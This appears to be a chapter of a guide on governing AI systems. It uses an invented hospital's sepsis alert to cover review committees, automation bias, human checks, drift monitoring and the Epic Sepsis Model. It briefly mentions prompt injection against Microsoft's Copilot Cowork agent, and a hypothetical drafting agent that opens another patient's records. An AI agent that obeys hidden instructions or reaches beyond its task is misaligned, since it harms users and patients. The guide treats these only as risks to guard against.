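The committee then questions the team, preferably in writing before the meeting so that the team has time to look things up. Each member should also write down a provisional decision before the discussion. Woodruff and colleagues had their experts score products separately for the same reason. The committee can usefully ask what test result would have led the team to recommend switching the system off. If the team can't name one, it probably ran its tests to support a decision it had already made.

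| Decision | When it fits | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system meets every criterion and the evidence survives testing | Unavailable, because the expected 27 extra untreated cases exceed the board's limit of 25 |
| Approve with conditions | Each remaining problem has a remedy, an owner and a date | Keep the alert on while the IT team finishes the warning to the wards |
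| Restrict | The evidence supports some uses but not others | Run the alert on general wards but not on the maternity ward |
| Refuse | The harm outweighs the benefit, or the team can't show that it doesn't | Switch the alert off |

A conditional approval also needs to state what happens if the condition isn't met. "Approved subject to further work on false alarms" doesn't oblige anyone to do the work. If the decision instead says "approval ends on 30 June unless the committee renews it", someone has to revisit the decision for the approval to continue.

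The minutes should name anyone who disagreed, with their reason and the evidence that would change their mind. This takes a few lines and gives the next reviewers a prediction to check. Some decisions have to go to a higher body. The hospital's committee can't waive a limit that the board set, so it has to escalate the alert regardless of its own view. Members also need a way to appeal to the board when they consider a decision unsafe, with a deadline for an answer, because a system already in production will keep running while they wait.

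### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors call good questioning of this kind "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies define it in SR 26-2 as continuing from development through monitoring and as needing people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to get changes made.

A reviewer who lacks expertise may not know which questions to ask. The invented hospital's finance director may be independent and powerful, but she might accept the 65% sensitivity for dialysis patients without asking whether the team measured it on the same patients it used to choose the threshold. If the team did, sensitivity will probably be lower for new patients.

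Lack of independence is harder to see from outside, because the reviewer may find the problem and then describe it as minor. A data scientist who will need the alert team's help next month has a reason to play the problem down. SR 26-2 cites misaligned incentives between the groups that develop models and those that validate them, and recommends clear accountability for such conflicts.

A reviewer who lacks standing can correctly identify a problem without getting anything changed. An auditor who checks only that a validation took place will still be satisfied, because the file contains a competent, critical report. Reviewers can test their standing by asking when a review last delayed or changed a system. If nobody remembers an example, either the teams' work is so good that it needed no changes or the reviews have no influence.

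According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation. A hospital too small for a validation department could therefore exchange reviewers with another hospital. The visiting reviewers would have expertise and independence but no standing in the hospital they review. The board could make up for that by requiring the team to answer every finding in writing.

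### Use before validation is complete

SR 26-2 says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but that a model may have to be used sooner, for example because of an urgent business need. In that case, sound practice is to pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people they affect, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

The guidance doesn't define "urgent" or set a time limit on such use. An organisation should do both, or the exception will become the normal route. Suppose the invented hospital wants to extend the alert to its emergency department during a severe flu season, before anyone has tested it there. A sudden rise in sepsis cases might count as urgent, but a launch date a manager has promised to the press would not. The committee could allow six weeks of use, with a nurse examining every patient on the usual schedule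 whether or not the alert goes off. It could also have the alert run silently, so the hospital collects test results while nobody relies on the scores.

### Company review boards

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) shaped much of the thinking about review inside technology companies. It describes an internal audit procedure called SMACTR, which stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors examine the system's intended use and possible social effects, identify who is involved, gather documents such as model cards and datasheets, test the system, and then compare the results with the company's principles and agree on remedies. Internal auditors can see code and plans before release, while outsiders rarely can, but they work for the company they are judging.

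Microsoft's current process starts with product teams answering a small set of factual questions. Software then directs them to the requirements that fit their answers. Cases go to a separate Sensitive Uses review if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The sepsis alert would need this review because a missed case can kill. Microsoft also has a class of restricted uses and doesn't allow deployments of outside AI applications that fall into it.

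| Microsoft's reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Reviews of generative AI products and features | Nearly 2,500 |
| Sensitive Uses cases | More than 450 |
| Share of those involving agents or similar autonomy | More than 30% |
| Share built for particular customers | Nearly 30% |
| Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019 | More than 1,900 |

Almost a quarter of all Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019 came in the latest year. The counts show the reviewers' workload but not how often the reviewers changed or stopped a product. In 2023 Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

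One case in Microsoft's report is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The reviewers and the company's testers identified hidden instructions in outside content, harmful output and inaccuracy as key risks. The product now asks the user to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the user permitted it in the original instructions. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on users reading what they approve, and a user in a hurry can permit everything at the start.

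According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications built on the models go through central expert risk reviews and several forums of their own. A separate council of senior managers and board members advises on long-term risks. Approving models and applications separately makes sense because a model's risks depend on its use. The Launch Review forum has expertise and probably standing, but because it sits inside the laboratory that builds the models, an outsider would want to know how independent it is, starting with whether its members' pay or promotion depends on the launch.

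### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has gone furthest in public towards automating this work. Until 2025, human evaluators did nearly all its reviews of privacy risks, risks to minors and the spread of harmful content, and they had to approve a product before it could reach users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (NPR, 2025) describes a plan, found in internal documents, to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default.

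Meta said the change would streamline decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones, and that it audited the system's decisions on projects that no person had assessed. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to put privacy first, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. The campaign group EPIC objected in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that risk assessment takes expertise from several disciplines. Katie Harbath, who used to work on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable and thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it.

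Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account. In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, he said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", but he confirmed the questionnaire and the automated response. People write rules in advance, for example on how a product must delete data, and software applies them. Issues that the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, go to a person.

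The two accounts differ less than they seem to. A person wrote the rule, but nobody may have judged whether it suits this product. The questionnaire is the weakest point, since a team that doesn't realise a feature will attract children will answer "no" to the question about children, and the software will accept that answer. An audit would catch this only if the auditors examined the product as well as the answers. It would also have to cover many reviews. Suppose a company automates 18,000 reviews a year, 1% of them miss a serious risk, and auditors check 2% of the total. They would examine 360 reviews and could expect to find about four of the 180 failures.

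The standing of Meta's reviewers may also have changed. The research firm EMARKETER cites a report by The Information that privacy teams could lose authority over launch delays. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk organisation. According to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*, insiders told the New York Times that at least 100 people were losing their jobs or moving to other roles. People Matters reported that Michel Protti, the executive in charge, wrote to staff that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable, and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas". Some of the affected teams seem to have handled the company's 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, the settlement requires an independent audit every other year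 until 2039, so outside auditors will be able to examine the new process.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) reports that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI fills in documents, points out legal requirements and scans proposals and code for problems. In most cases it does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Manual work is meant to be "the fallback". Protti writes that the program identifies risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently. These benefits are plausible, particularly for rules on data deletion that a tired person might forget. But he gives no error rate and no comparison with the old process, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews have become better or only faster.

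Meta has published a comparison for a different task, removing posts that break its rules. In November 2026 it said its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) complained that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both claims could be true, since an average can improve while results for smaller languages get worse. Product reviews are also harder to score than moderation decisions, because the harm from a bad launch may take months to appear.

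### How reviewers go wrong

Reviewers who see many cases but few serious problems are likely to miss some of those problems. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a risk file differs from scanning an image, but expecting nothing to be wrong probably makes reviewers miss more problems too. A company with 20,000 reviews a year would have to complete about 80 every working day. Sorting by tier helps more than asking reviewers to concentrate, because it raises the share of difficult cases among those they see.

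Reviewers who are under pressure to approve a launch often also defer to the developers. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new model for estimating how much the bank's investment office could lose in a day. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the office had pressed for quick approval and that the reviewers had relied mainly on test results the office submitted. They didn't compare the new figures with the old ones, because they expected the more sophisticated model to be more accurate. Staff ran part of the model by copying data between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The new model roughly halved the office's estimated risk while the office was building up positions that lost the bank about $6 billion.

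The reviewers had the expertise to find the error, and comparing the two models would have given them a reason to look for it. The same check takes little effort in the invented hospital. When a new version of the alert makes R2 look much smaller, the committee should ask whether the ward changed or only the calculation did.

A newer problem arises when a language model drafts the risk assessment and a person approves it. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have the information to see it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested for this bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in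 three of the six. Average accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, although all the physicians were free to ignore the advice.

The experiment was small and concerned diagnoses, not risk reviews. Automation bias is, if anything, more likely in a risk review, because a physician can compare the advice with the patient's symptoms, while a reviewer may have only the draft. Missing risks are again the main danger, because if the draft omits R2, the committee has no claim about it to dispute.

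One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they read the draft. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people. Designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by deciding for themselves first, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked these designs least. A committee could have each member write down the three worst risks before opening the draft, though it should expect some complaints.

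An organisation with as many reviews as Meta might want to use a second model to check the first. Before relying on it, the organisation would have to test the second model on assessments with known omissions, because Microsoft says its researchers found significant validity gaps in evaluations where one AI system assesses another's outputs.

### Output checkers as a safeguard

Many risk registers contain the line "a person checks every output", and reviewers often accept it without asking how many errors the person catches. The evidence suggests they should ask. In a simulation in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one of the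 20 dealt with all four. They sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

The invented hospital assumed that doctors would catch eight of every ten wrong doses in the drafting assistant's discharge letters and miss two a month. If they caught only a third, as in this simulation, nearly seven patients a month would go home with wrong instructions. The simulated errors may have been harder or easier to spot than a wrong dose, so the hospital has reason to measure its own rate instead of using either figure.

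Experience helps reviewers reject wrong suggestions, but not enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80% and 20% of the time.

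Officials have also begun to question the value of having a human in the loop. In May 2026 executives of the Bank of England and of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). The following month the FSB asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026).

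Making a manager accountable for wrong doses doesn't require anyone to read thousands of outputs, and it gives the manager a reason to find out whether the checks work. But accountability doesn't prevent wrong doses by itself, so the checks are still needed.

There is also a good case for keeping output checkers. A check that catches a third of the errors still prevents a third of the harm, and the mistake is to record it as catching 80%. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. A human check is therefore most promising where the person knows something the system doesn't.

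Nurses who respond to the sepsis alert can check it by examining the patient. A doctor who proofreads a letter may be relying on memory and the letter itself. The hospital could improve the proofreading by showing the prescription record beside each dose, so that the doctor compares the two instead of judging whether the dose looks right.

Irreversible actions also justify a check that would take too much effort to apply to every action. Google's browsing agent requires a person to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. A separate model reviews the agent's other proposed actions and vetoes those that don't fit the user's request. People then have fewer confirmations to read, so they are more likely to read them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC likewise suggests that banks may adjust human involvement to the volume of outputs and their consequences.

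A committee should ask for a measured catch rate before it counts a human check as a safeguard. Each month, the hospital could add a few invented letters with wrong doses to the doctors' queue, make sure none are sent out, and count how many the doctors correct. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto screeners' displays. The doctors should know that the tests happen but not which letters are tests. The hospital shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, or the doctors will learn to look for test letters instead of errors.

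### Deciding on the sepsis alert

The committee at the invented hospital has twenty minutes and a one-page brief. These questions are worth most of the time:

| Question | Answer that should worry the committee |
|---|---|
| Who outside the team repeated the test of the laboratory feed? | Nobody; the team's own technician ran the only test, on a day everyone knew about |
| Did you choose the dialysis threshold using the same 120 patients you tested it on? | Yes, so sensitivity for new patients is probably below 65% |
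| How often do staff act on alerts at night? | "We assume it's about the same as by day" |
| How many patients would doctors have treated in time without the alert? | "That's hard to know", with no plan to check a sample |
| Who can switch the alert off at three in the morning, and has anyone tried? | The deputy medical director, who is asleep |
| May we hear from the kidney ward's senior nurse? | "We've summarised her concerns" |

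Suppose the tester finds that the IT desk noticed the old file within a day, that November's response rate was indeed 88%, and that 30 of the 50 sampled patients were already on antibiotics. The alert may then have led to earlier treatment for the other 40%, or about 25 of the 63 patients a month. This benefit is much smaller than the brief implied, but it probably still justifies the time staff spend on false alarms, if acting on an alert means a short examination.

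The committee could then reasonably approve the alert until 30 June 2027 on these conditions:

1. The board agrees in writing to exceed its limit of 25 extra untreated cases, having seen the estimate of 27 and the ranges around it.
2. The IT desk phones the wards whenever the feed fails, until the automatic warning is ready on 31 January.
3. The team measures the response rate at night by the end of January, and reports the overall rate every month.
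4. The team tests the dialysis threshold on new patients and reports the result with its range. With about ten sepsis cases a month in this group, even six months of data would leave a margin of about 12 percentage points either way.
5. The alert stays off on the maternity ward.
6. A senior nurse on every shift has the authority and the instructions to switch the alert off.

If the old file had gone unnoticed for two weeks, R1 would exceed the limit for a single event, and the committee should instead suspend the alert until the check on the age of results works. If staff ignored most alerts at night, the committee could restrict the alert to daytime, provided everyone on the wards knew it was off at night.

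The minutes should record the senior nurse's objection and the response rate that would prove her right. Under the old threshold, the alert caught an estimated 50% of sepsis cases in dialysis patients. If staff acted on 88% of those alerts, they responded to 44 of every 100 dialysis patients with sepsis. The new, lower threshold catches 65%, so it is better only if staff on the kidney ward act on more than about 68% of their alerts. If their response rate falls below that, the extra false alarms will have harmed dialysis patients more than the lower threshold helped them, and the committee should reverse the change.

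## Watching the system after approval and reopening the review

The committee approved the sepsis alert on evidence that can go out of date. For example, staff may answer fewer alerts by February, and the laboratory may change its software in March. Monitoring means collecting data from the running system to check whether the reasons for the approval still hold. Monitoring is of little use unless somebody has to act on the result, so the invented hospital gives each major risk a measurement, a threshold, an owner and an action.

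| Risk | Measurement | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: laboratory feed fails unnoticed | Arrival and age of laboratory results, checked continuously | No results for fifteen minutes, or a file with old dates | Head of clinical IT | The IT desk phones the wards, and the senior nurse on shift switches the alert off until results are current |
| R2: staff stop acting on alerts | Share of alerts that staff act on, each month | Below 84% in any month, or below 87.6% on average since approval | Chief nurse | Find the cause within a week (84%); ask the committee to review the approval (87.6%) |
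| R3: dialysis patients | Sensitivity for dialysis patients and for others, over ten months | A gap of more than 10 percentage points | Lead kidney doctor | Retest the dialysis threshold and report to the committee |
| R3: extra false alarms on the kidney ward | Response rate on that ward | Below 68% | Lead kidney doctor | Ask the committee to restore the old threshold |

R2 has two thresholds because the board's limit of 87.6% would give too many false alarms on its own. If staff really act on 88% of alerts, a month with 300 alerts will fall below that limit by chance about four times in ten, and the chief nurse would soon stop looking into it. A month below 84% would happen by chance only about once in five years, so it deserves an immediate investigation.

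Many organisations lack part of this chain. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies of AI in medical use, found that monitoring led to action more readily when it came with owners, escalation routes and planned corrections. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect signals from a running system to the people accountable for it.

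### What the hospital can see at once

Missing data, changes in the inputs and the number of alerts are visible within hours or days, because measuring them doesn't require knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis.

Drift is a change after deployment in the input data, or in how inputs relate to outcomes. Banks often measure changes in input data with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category now with the share when the model was built or tested:

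PSI = sum of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose 10% of the invented hospital's patients had no lactate value when the team tested the alert, and 30% have none now.

| Category | Expected | Actual | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lactate value | 10% | 30% | 0.20 × ln(0.30/0.10) = 0.22 |
| Lactate value present | 90% | 70% | −0.20 × ln(0.70/0.90) = 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.27 |

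By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 calls for action, so the hospital should investigate. But the rule doesn't account for how much harm a change does. If the share without lactate had risen only to 20%, the PSI would be 0.08, which counts as little change, even though 200 more patients a month would get a score without a lactate result.

The alert's software fills in a normal value for missing lactate, so the hospital's monitor can detect missing results only if it reads the data before that step. If a restart resends yesterday's file, the values have their usual distribution and the PSI stays near zero, so only a check on the age of the results would catch the fault.

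The PSI can be high even if the alert has not got worse, for example because doctors have stopped ordering lactate tests for patients who didn't need them.

Alert volume can reveal faults that nobody thought to monitor. The hospital's alert goes off about 70 times a week, and a fall to 35 would almost certainly not be due to chance. Daily counts are less informative, because the usual ten alerts drop to five or fewer by chance about once every two weeks. The weekly count is therefore useful for detecting slow faults, but the hospital still needs the alarm on the feed for sudden ones.

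### What comes late

To measure sensitivity, the hospital has to know who had sepsis, which can take weeks of waiting for test results and reading records. Even then, a month's figure is imprecise. The standard error, a measure of how far a result typically strays from the true value by chance, is:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the sensitivity and n is the number of sepsis cases. With a sensitivity of 70%:

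- For all patients, with 100 cases a month, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points.
- For dialysis patients, with 10 cases a month, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 14.5 percentage points.

If the true sensitivity is 70%, the figure measured in one month could be anywhere from about 61% to 79% for the whole hospital, and from about 42% to 98% for dialysis patients. The hospital needs ten months of data to measure R3 as precisely as it measures the whole population in one month. If sensitivity for dialysis patients fell from 65% to 40% at the start of those ten months, about 25 more of them would have gone without a warning by the end.

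The hospital can shorten the wait by pooling results with other hospitals that use the same model. It can also have a doctor read the record of every dialysis patient whose case the model missed. Four missed cases a month are too few for a reliable percentage, but if all four patients had dialysis the day before, the doctor might spot the cause.

Another option is a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up each period's shortfall so that a small but lasting decline eventually crosses a threshold. *KAISEN* (2026) tested one on clinical risk models with artificial shifts in the data. The CUSUM raised 27 false alarms and detected 40 of the 48 shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, or six weeks of admissions at the invented hospital. In a smaller test on diabetes and sepsis, the strictest setting raised no false alarms, but its average delay was about four times that of the most sensitive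 setting. *KAISEN* therefore warns against treating zero false alarms as the goal, since a model that has got worse keeps scoring patients during the delay.

Outcomes are also the only direct evidence of concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. If doctors started giving paracetamol earlier, for example, fewer patients with sepsis would have a fever. Sepsis patients are only 5% of admissions, so the hospital's overall temperature readings would hardly change, but a model that relies on fever would miss more cases.

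### When treatment changes the outcome

When an alert helps prevent the condition it predicts, it can look wrong in the data used to evaluate it. For example, one widely used definition of sepsis requires organ damage as well as suspected infection. If an alert leads to antibiotics early enough to prevent the damage, the patient never meets the definition, and the alert counts as a false alarm.

In the invented hospital, the alert may lead to earlier treatment for about 25 patients a month. In the extreme case where all 25 avoid organ damage, the figures would change like this:

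| | Without the effect of treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 100 | 75 |
| Cases the alert caught | 70 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 60% |
| Share of 300 alerts that were correct | 23% | 15% |

A committee that saw only the right-hand column might withdraw the alert, even though those results look poor because the alert helped so many patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, although the model had not changed.

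Alerts can also make the system look more accurate than it is. Automated definitions of sepsis usually identify suspected infection from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, the patient may be recorded as a sepsis case that the alert caught.

Ansari and colleagues discuss several remedies. A hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, which gives accurate figures but may put those patients at risk once staff rely on the alert. It could track deaths instead, but these also depend on the season and on how well treatment works. Their own method estimates how many cases the alert prevented and adds them back:

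True sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases) = 1 − 30 / (75 + 25) = 70%

The 25 are difficult to find. The method estimates them from how much treatment lowers the risk and how treatment has changed since the alert began. This requires data on everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and nobody can test whether something is missing. So far the method has worked in simulations, for models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, whereas a sepsis alert keeps updating its scores.

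The sepsis rate among patients without an alert avoids this problem, because the alert doesn't change their treatment. That rate is currently 30 in 1,700, or about 18 per 1,000. A lasting rise would be a real warning, provided that sepsis itself hasn't become more common. The rate is reliable only if staff don't use the scores in other ways. If bed managers move low-scoring patients out of monitored beds, for example, the scores affect their care too.

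### What existing tools watch

Most of the monitoring tools reviewed by Naveed and colleagues lack evidence from live production. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, nine tested it in production, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and the rest reported no formal evaluation.

None of the review's 94 sources covered monitoring for more than four of the five layers of a production system, and the servers and network also got the least attention. Only two sources covered concept drift, though it affects whether predictions are still right more directly than a change in the inputs does. In the invented hospital, a typical tool would probably detect missing lactate values but not alerts going to the pager of a nurse who had gone home.

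Finding a fault's cause is harder than detecting the fault. Software usually runs the checks and sends the alarms, but people still do most of the investigation. Tracing a fault across components was the most frequently reported problem, in 31 sources, and few tools helped with it. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, in 30 sources. If the number of sepsis alerts suddenly dropped, a monitor could report it, but someone would still have to work out whether the laboratory, the model or the pagers had caused the drop.

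When a language model acts in several steps, monitoring needs to cover the steps as well as the result. Suppose the hospital's drafting assistant can look up records and send letters. It might write a correct letter after opening another patient's file, and the letter would show no sign of that breach of privacy. Naveed and colleagues also describe agents that repeat themselves in loops, pass invalid instructions to other software or finish only part of a task. To find such faults, the hospital needs a log of every record the assistant opened and every action it took.

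Many tools have a second language model judge those logs and outputs. There is little evidence on how reliable these judges are in production. Of the 50 sources that covered generative AI, 33 were websites of monitoring tools. Some of these sites report high customer numbers or volumes, but those figures don't show that the tool detects faults.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model spread faster than the evidence for it. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It was the commercial model that scored 0.63 and missed 67% of sepsis cases in the 2021 Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It also raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, and only about 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

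Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually suspect an infection before they order antibiotics, so a warning after that adds little.

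Before the Michigan results came out, the pandemic exposed a different problem, a surge in alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure whether the extra alerts were correct, but even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward that is short of staff.

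In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on about 227,000 visits to four US health systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
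| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site, but the sites differed a lot. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff far too many alerts. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the model predicts sepsis, because clinicians were receiving the alerts, which could have prompted the orders that count towards a sepsis diagnosis.

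Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided that distortion. They tested the second version, without local adjustment, at three Boston-area hospitals while staff couldn't see its scores. The model scored 0.86 when judged once per hospital stay, with six false alerts for every correct one, but only 0.62 when judged on its repeated predictions during a stay, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The second pair of figures is closer to what a nurse experiences, since the model produces a new score every fifteen minutes.

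To reduce the number of alerts, Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours. But when Tuttle and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour silence, the score fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, because early false alarms suppressed later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital should therefore test a silencing rule on its own records before using it.

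### Which step would have caught the problem

A local test before launch would have been the surest way to catch the first version's weakness. The Michigan hospital had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so it could have run the model for a month without showing anyone the scores and measured the 33% sensitivity to within about six percentage points. That would have been precise enough to show that the model missed most cases.

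The question might have come up in an earlier step. A hospital that wrote its own definition of sepsis into its acceptability criteria would have noticed that Epic's figures used a different one. In a hazard analysis, the hospital could have asked whether the model was detecting sepsis or the doctors' suspicion of it, as Rismani and colleagues asked about the Dutch sepsis predictor. But it would have needed to know that antibiotics were an input, and suppliers don't always disclose such details.

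Drift monitoring would probably not have helped, because it compares a system with its own past and this model performed poorly from the start. Counting alerts in April 2020 helped with the burden on staff but not with the missed cases.

Monitoring also has to include checking for better alternatives. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, three years after the second came out. Some may have had good reasons, but each should be able to justify the choice with a recent local test.

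### False alarms among the people who watch

Staff who monitor the system can get as tired of false alarms as nurses do. Suppose the hypothetical hospital runs 20 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The IT desk would get about six false alarms a month, and more if the thresholds fit the data poorly.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shows how much the amount of data matters. He simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset with 14 variables, where the data changed only by chance, and set the PSI's alarm threshold at 0.2.

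| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

Singh's version of the PSI sorts values into ten groups. With 50 records, each group holds about five, so one or two extra records can change a group's share a lot. The hospital admits about 66 patients a day. At that volume, a daily PSI on blood pressure alone would give a false alarm roughly one day in six, and daily checks on 14 such variables would give at least one on most days. A weekly PSI would have about 460 patients and few false alarms. The lactate calculation is much steadier because it has only two categories.

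A good monitor should detect drift as well as raise few false alarms. One method in Singh's tests raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the artificial drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 and detected large shifts on up to 90% of days. These results come from one dataset and simple shifts, so a hospital should try the methods on its own past data before choosing one.

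One fault can also set off many alarms. If the laboratory feed fails, the hospital may get separate alarms about missing results, drift, alert volume and the kidney-injury warning. The IT desk should receive them as one incident, with the most likely common cause listed first.

Some systems automatically retrain the model after each alarm, which can make the model worse even when the alarm is correct. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested this with models that learn continuously from new data. More correct alarms went with higher error rates in 12 of 29 setups and with lower error rates in two. These are correlations, and they depended on how the researchers counted an alarm as correct. Retraining could also harm the sepsis alert. If the hospital used records in which early treatment had prevented sepsis, the new model could learn to rate similar patients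 as low risk.

### Events that reopen the review

A review should reopen when something happens that could undermine the reasons for approval, because waiting for the next annual review would leave patients at risk.

| Event | Example in the invented hospital | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | The laboratory replaces its analysers | Units, missing values and the feed checks, before the change |
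| New model version | The team retrains the alert | Sensitivity by patient group and the alert threshold, with the new version running unseen beside the old one |
| New use | Bed managers start using the scores | The system's tier, and the risks of the new use |
| Incident | A patient dies after the alert missed sepsis | That case, similar cases and the risk register |
| Breached threshold | Staff act on only 82% of alerts in a month | The cause, and whether the approval still holds |

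The size of the review should match the event. A new pager supplier may need a day of testing, while a new model should go through nearly all of the original review. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends setting the criteria for an update in advance, documenting its approval, and remaining able to suspend the system or return to the old version. Purchased systems need the same controls, so the hospital's contract should require the supplier to announce updates before installing them. The Federal Reserve likewise tells banks to monitor suppliers' models and compare their outputs with real outcomes.

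Precise thresholds can still trigger unnecessary revalidations. *SMART*, a documentation format for clinical AI, gives an example in which a model needs revalidation if its accuracy score falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%. With 300 sepsis cases a quarter, a relative change of 10% would happen by chance about once in twelve quarters. That may be tolerable for one model, but a hospital with 40 such models would face about three unnecessary revalidations every quarter.

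### Incidents and rollback

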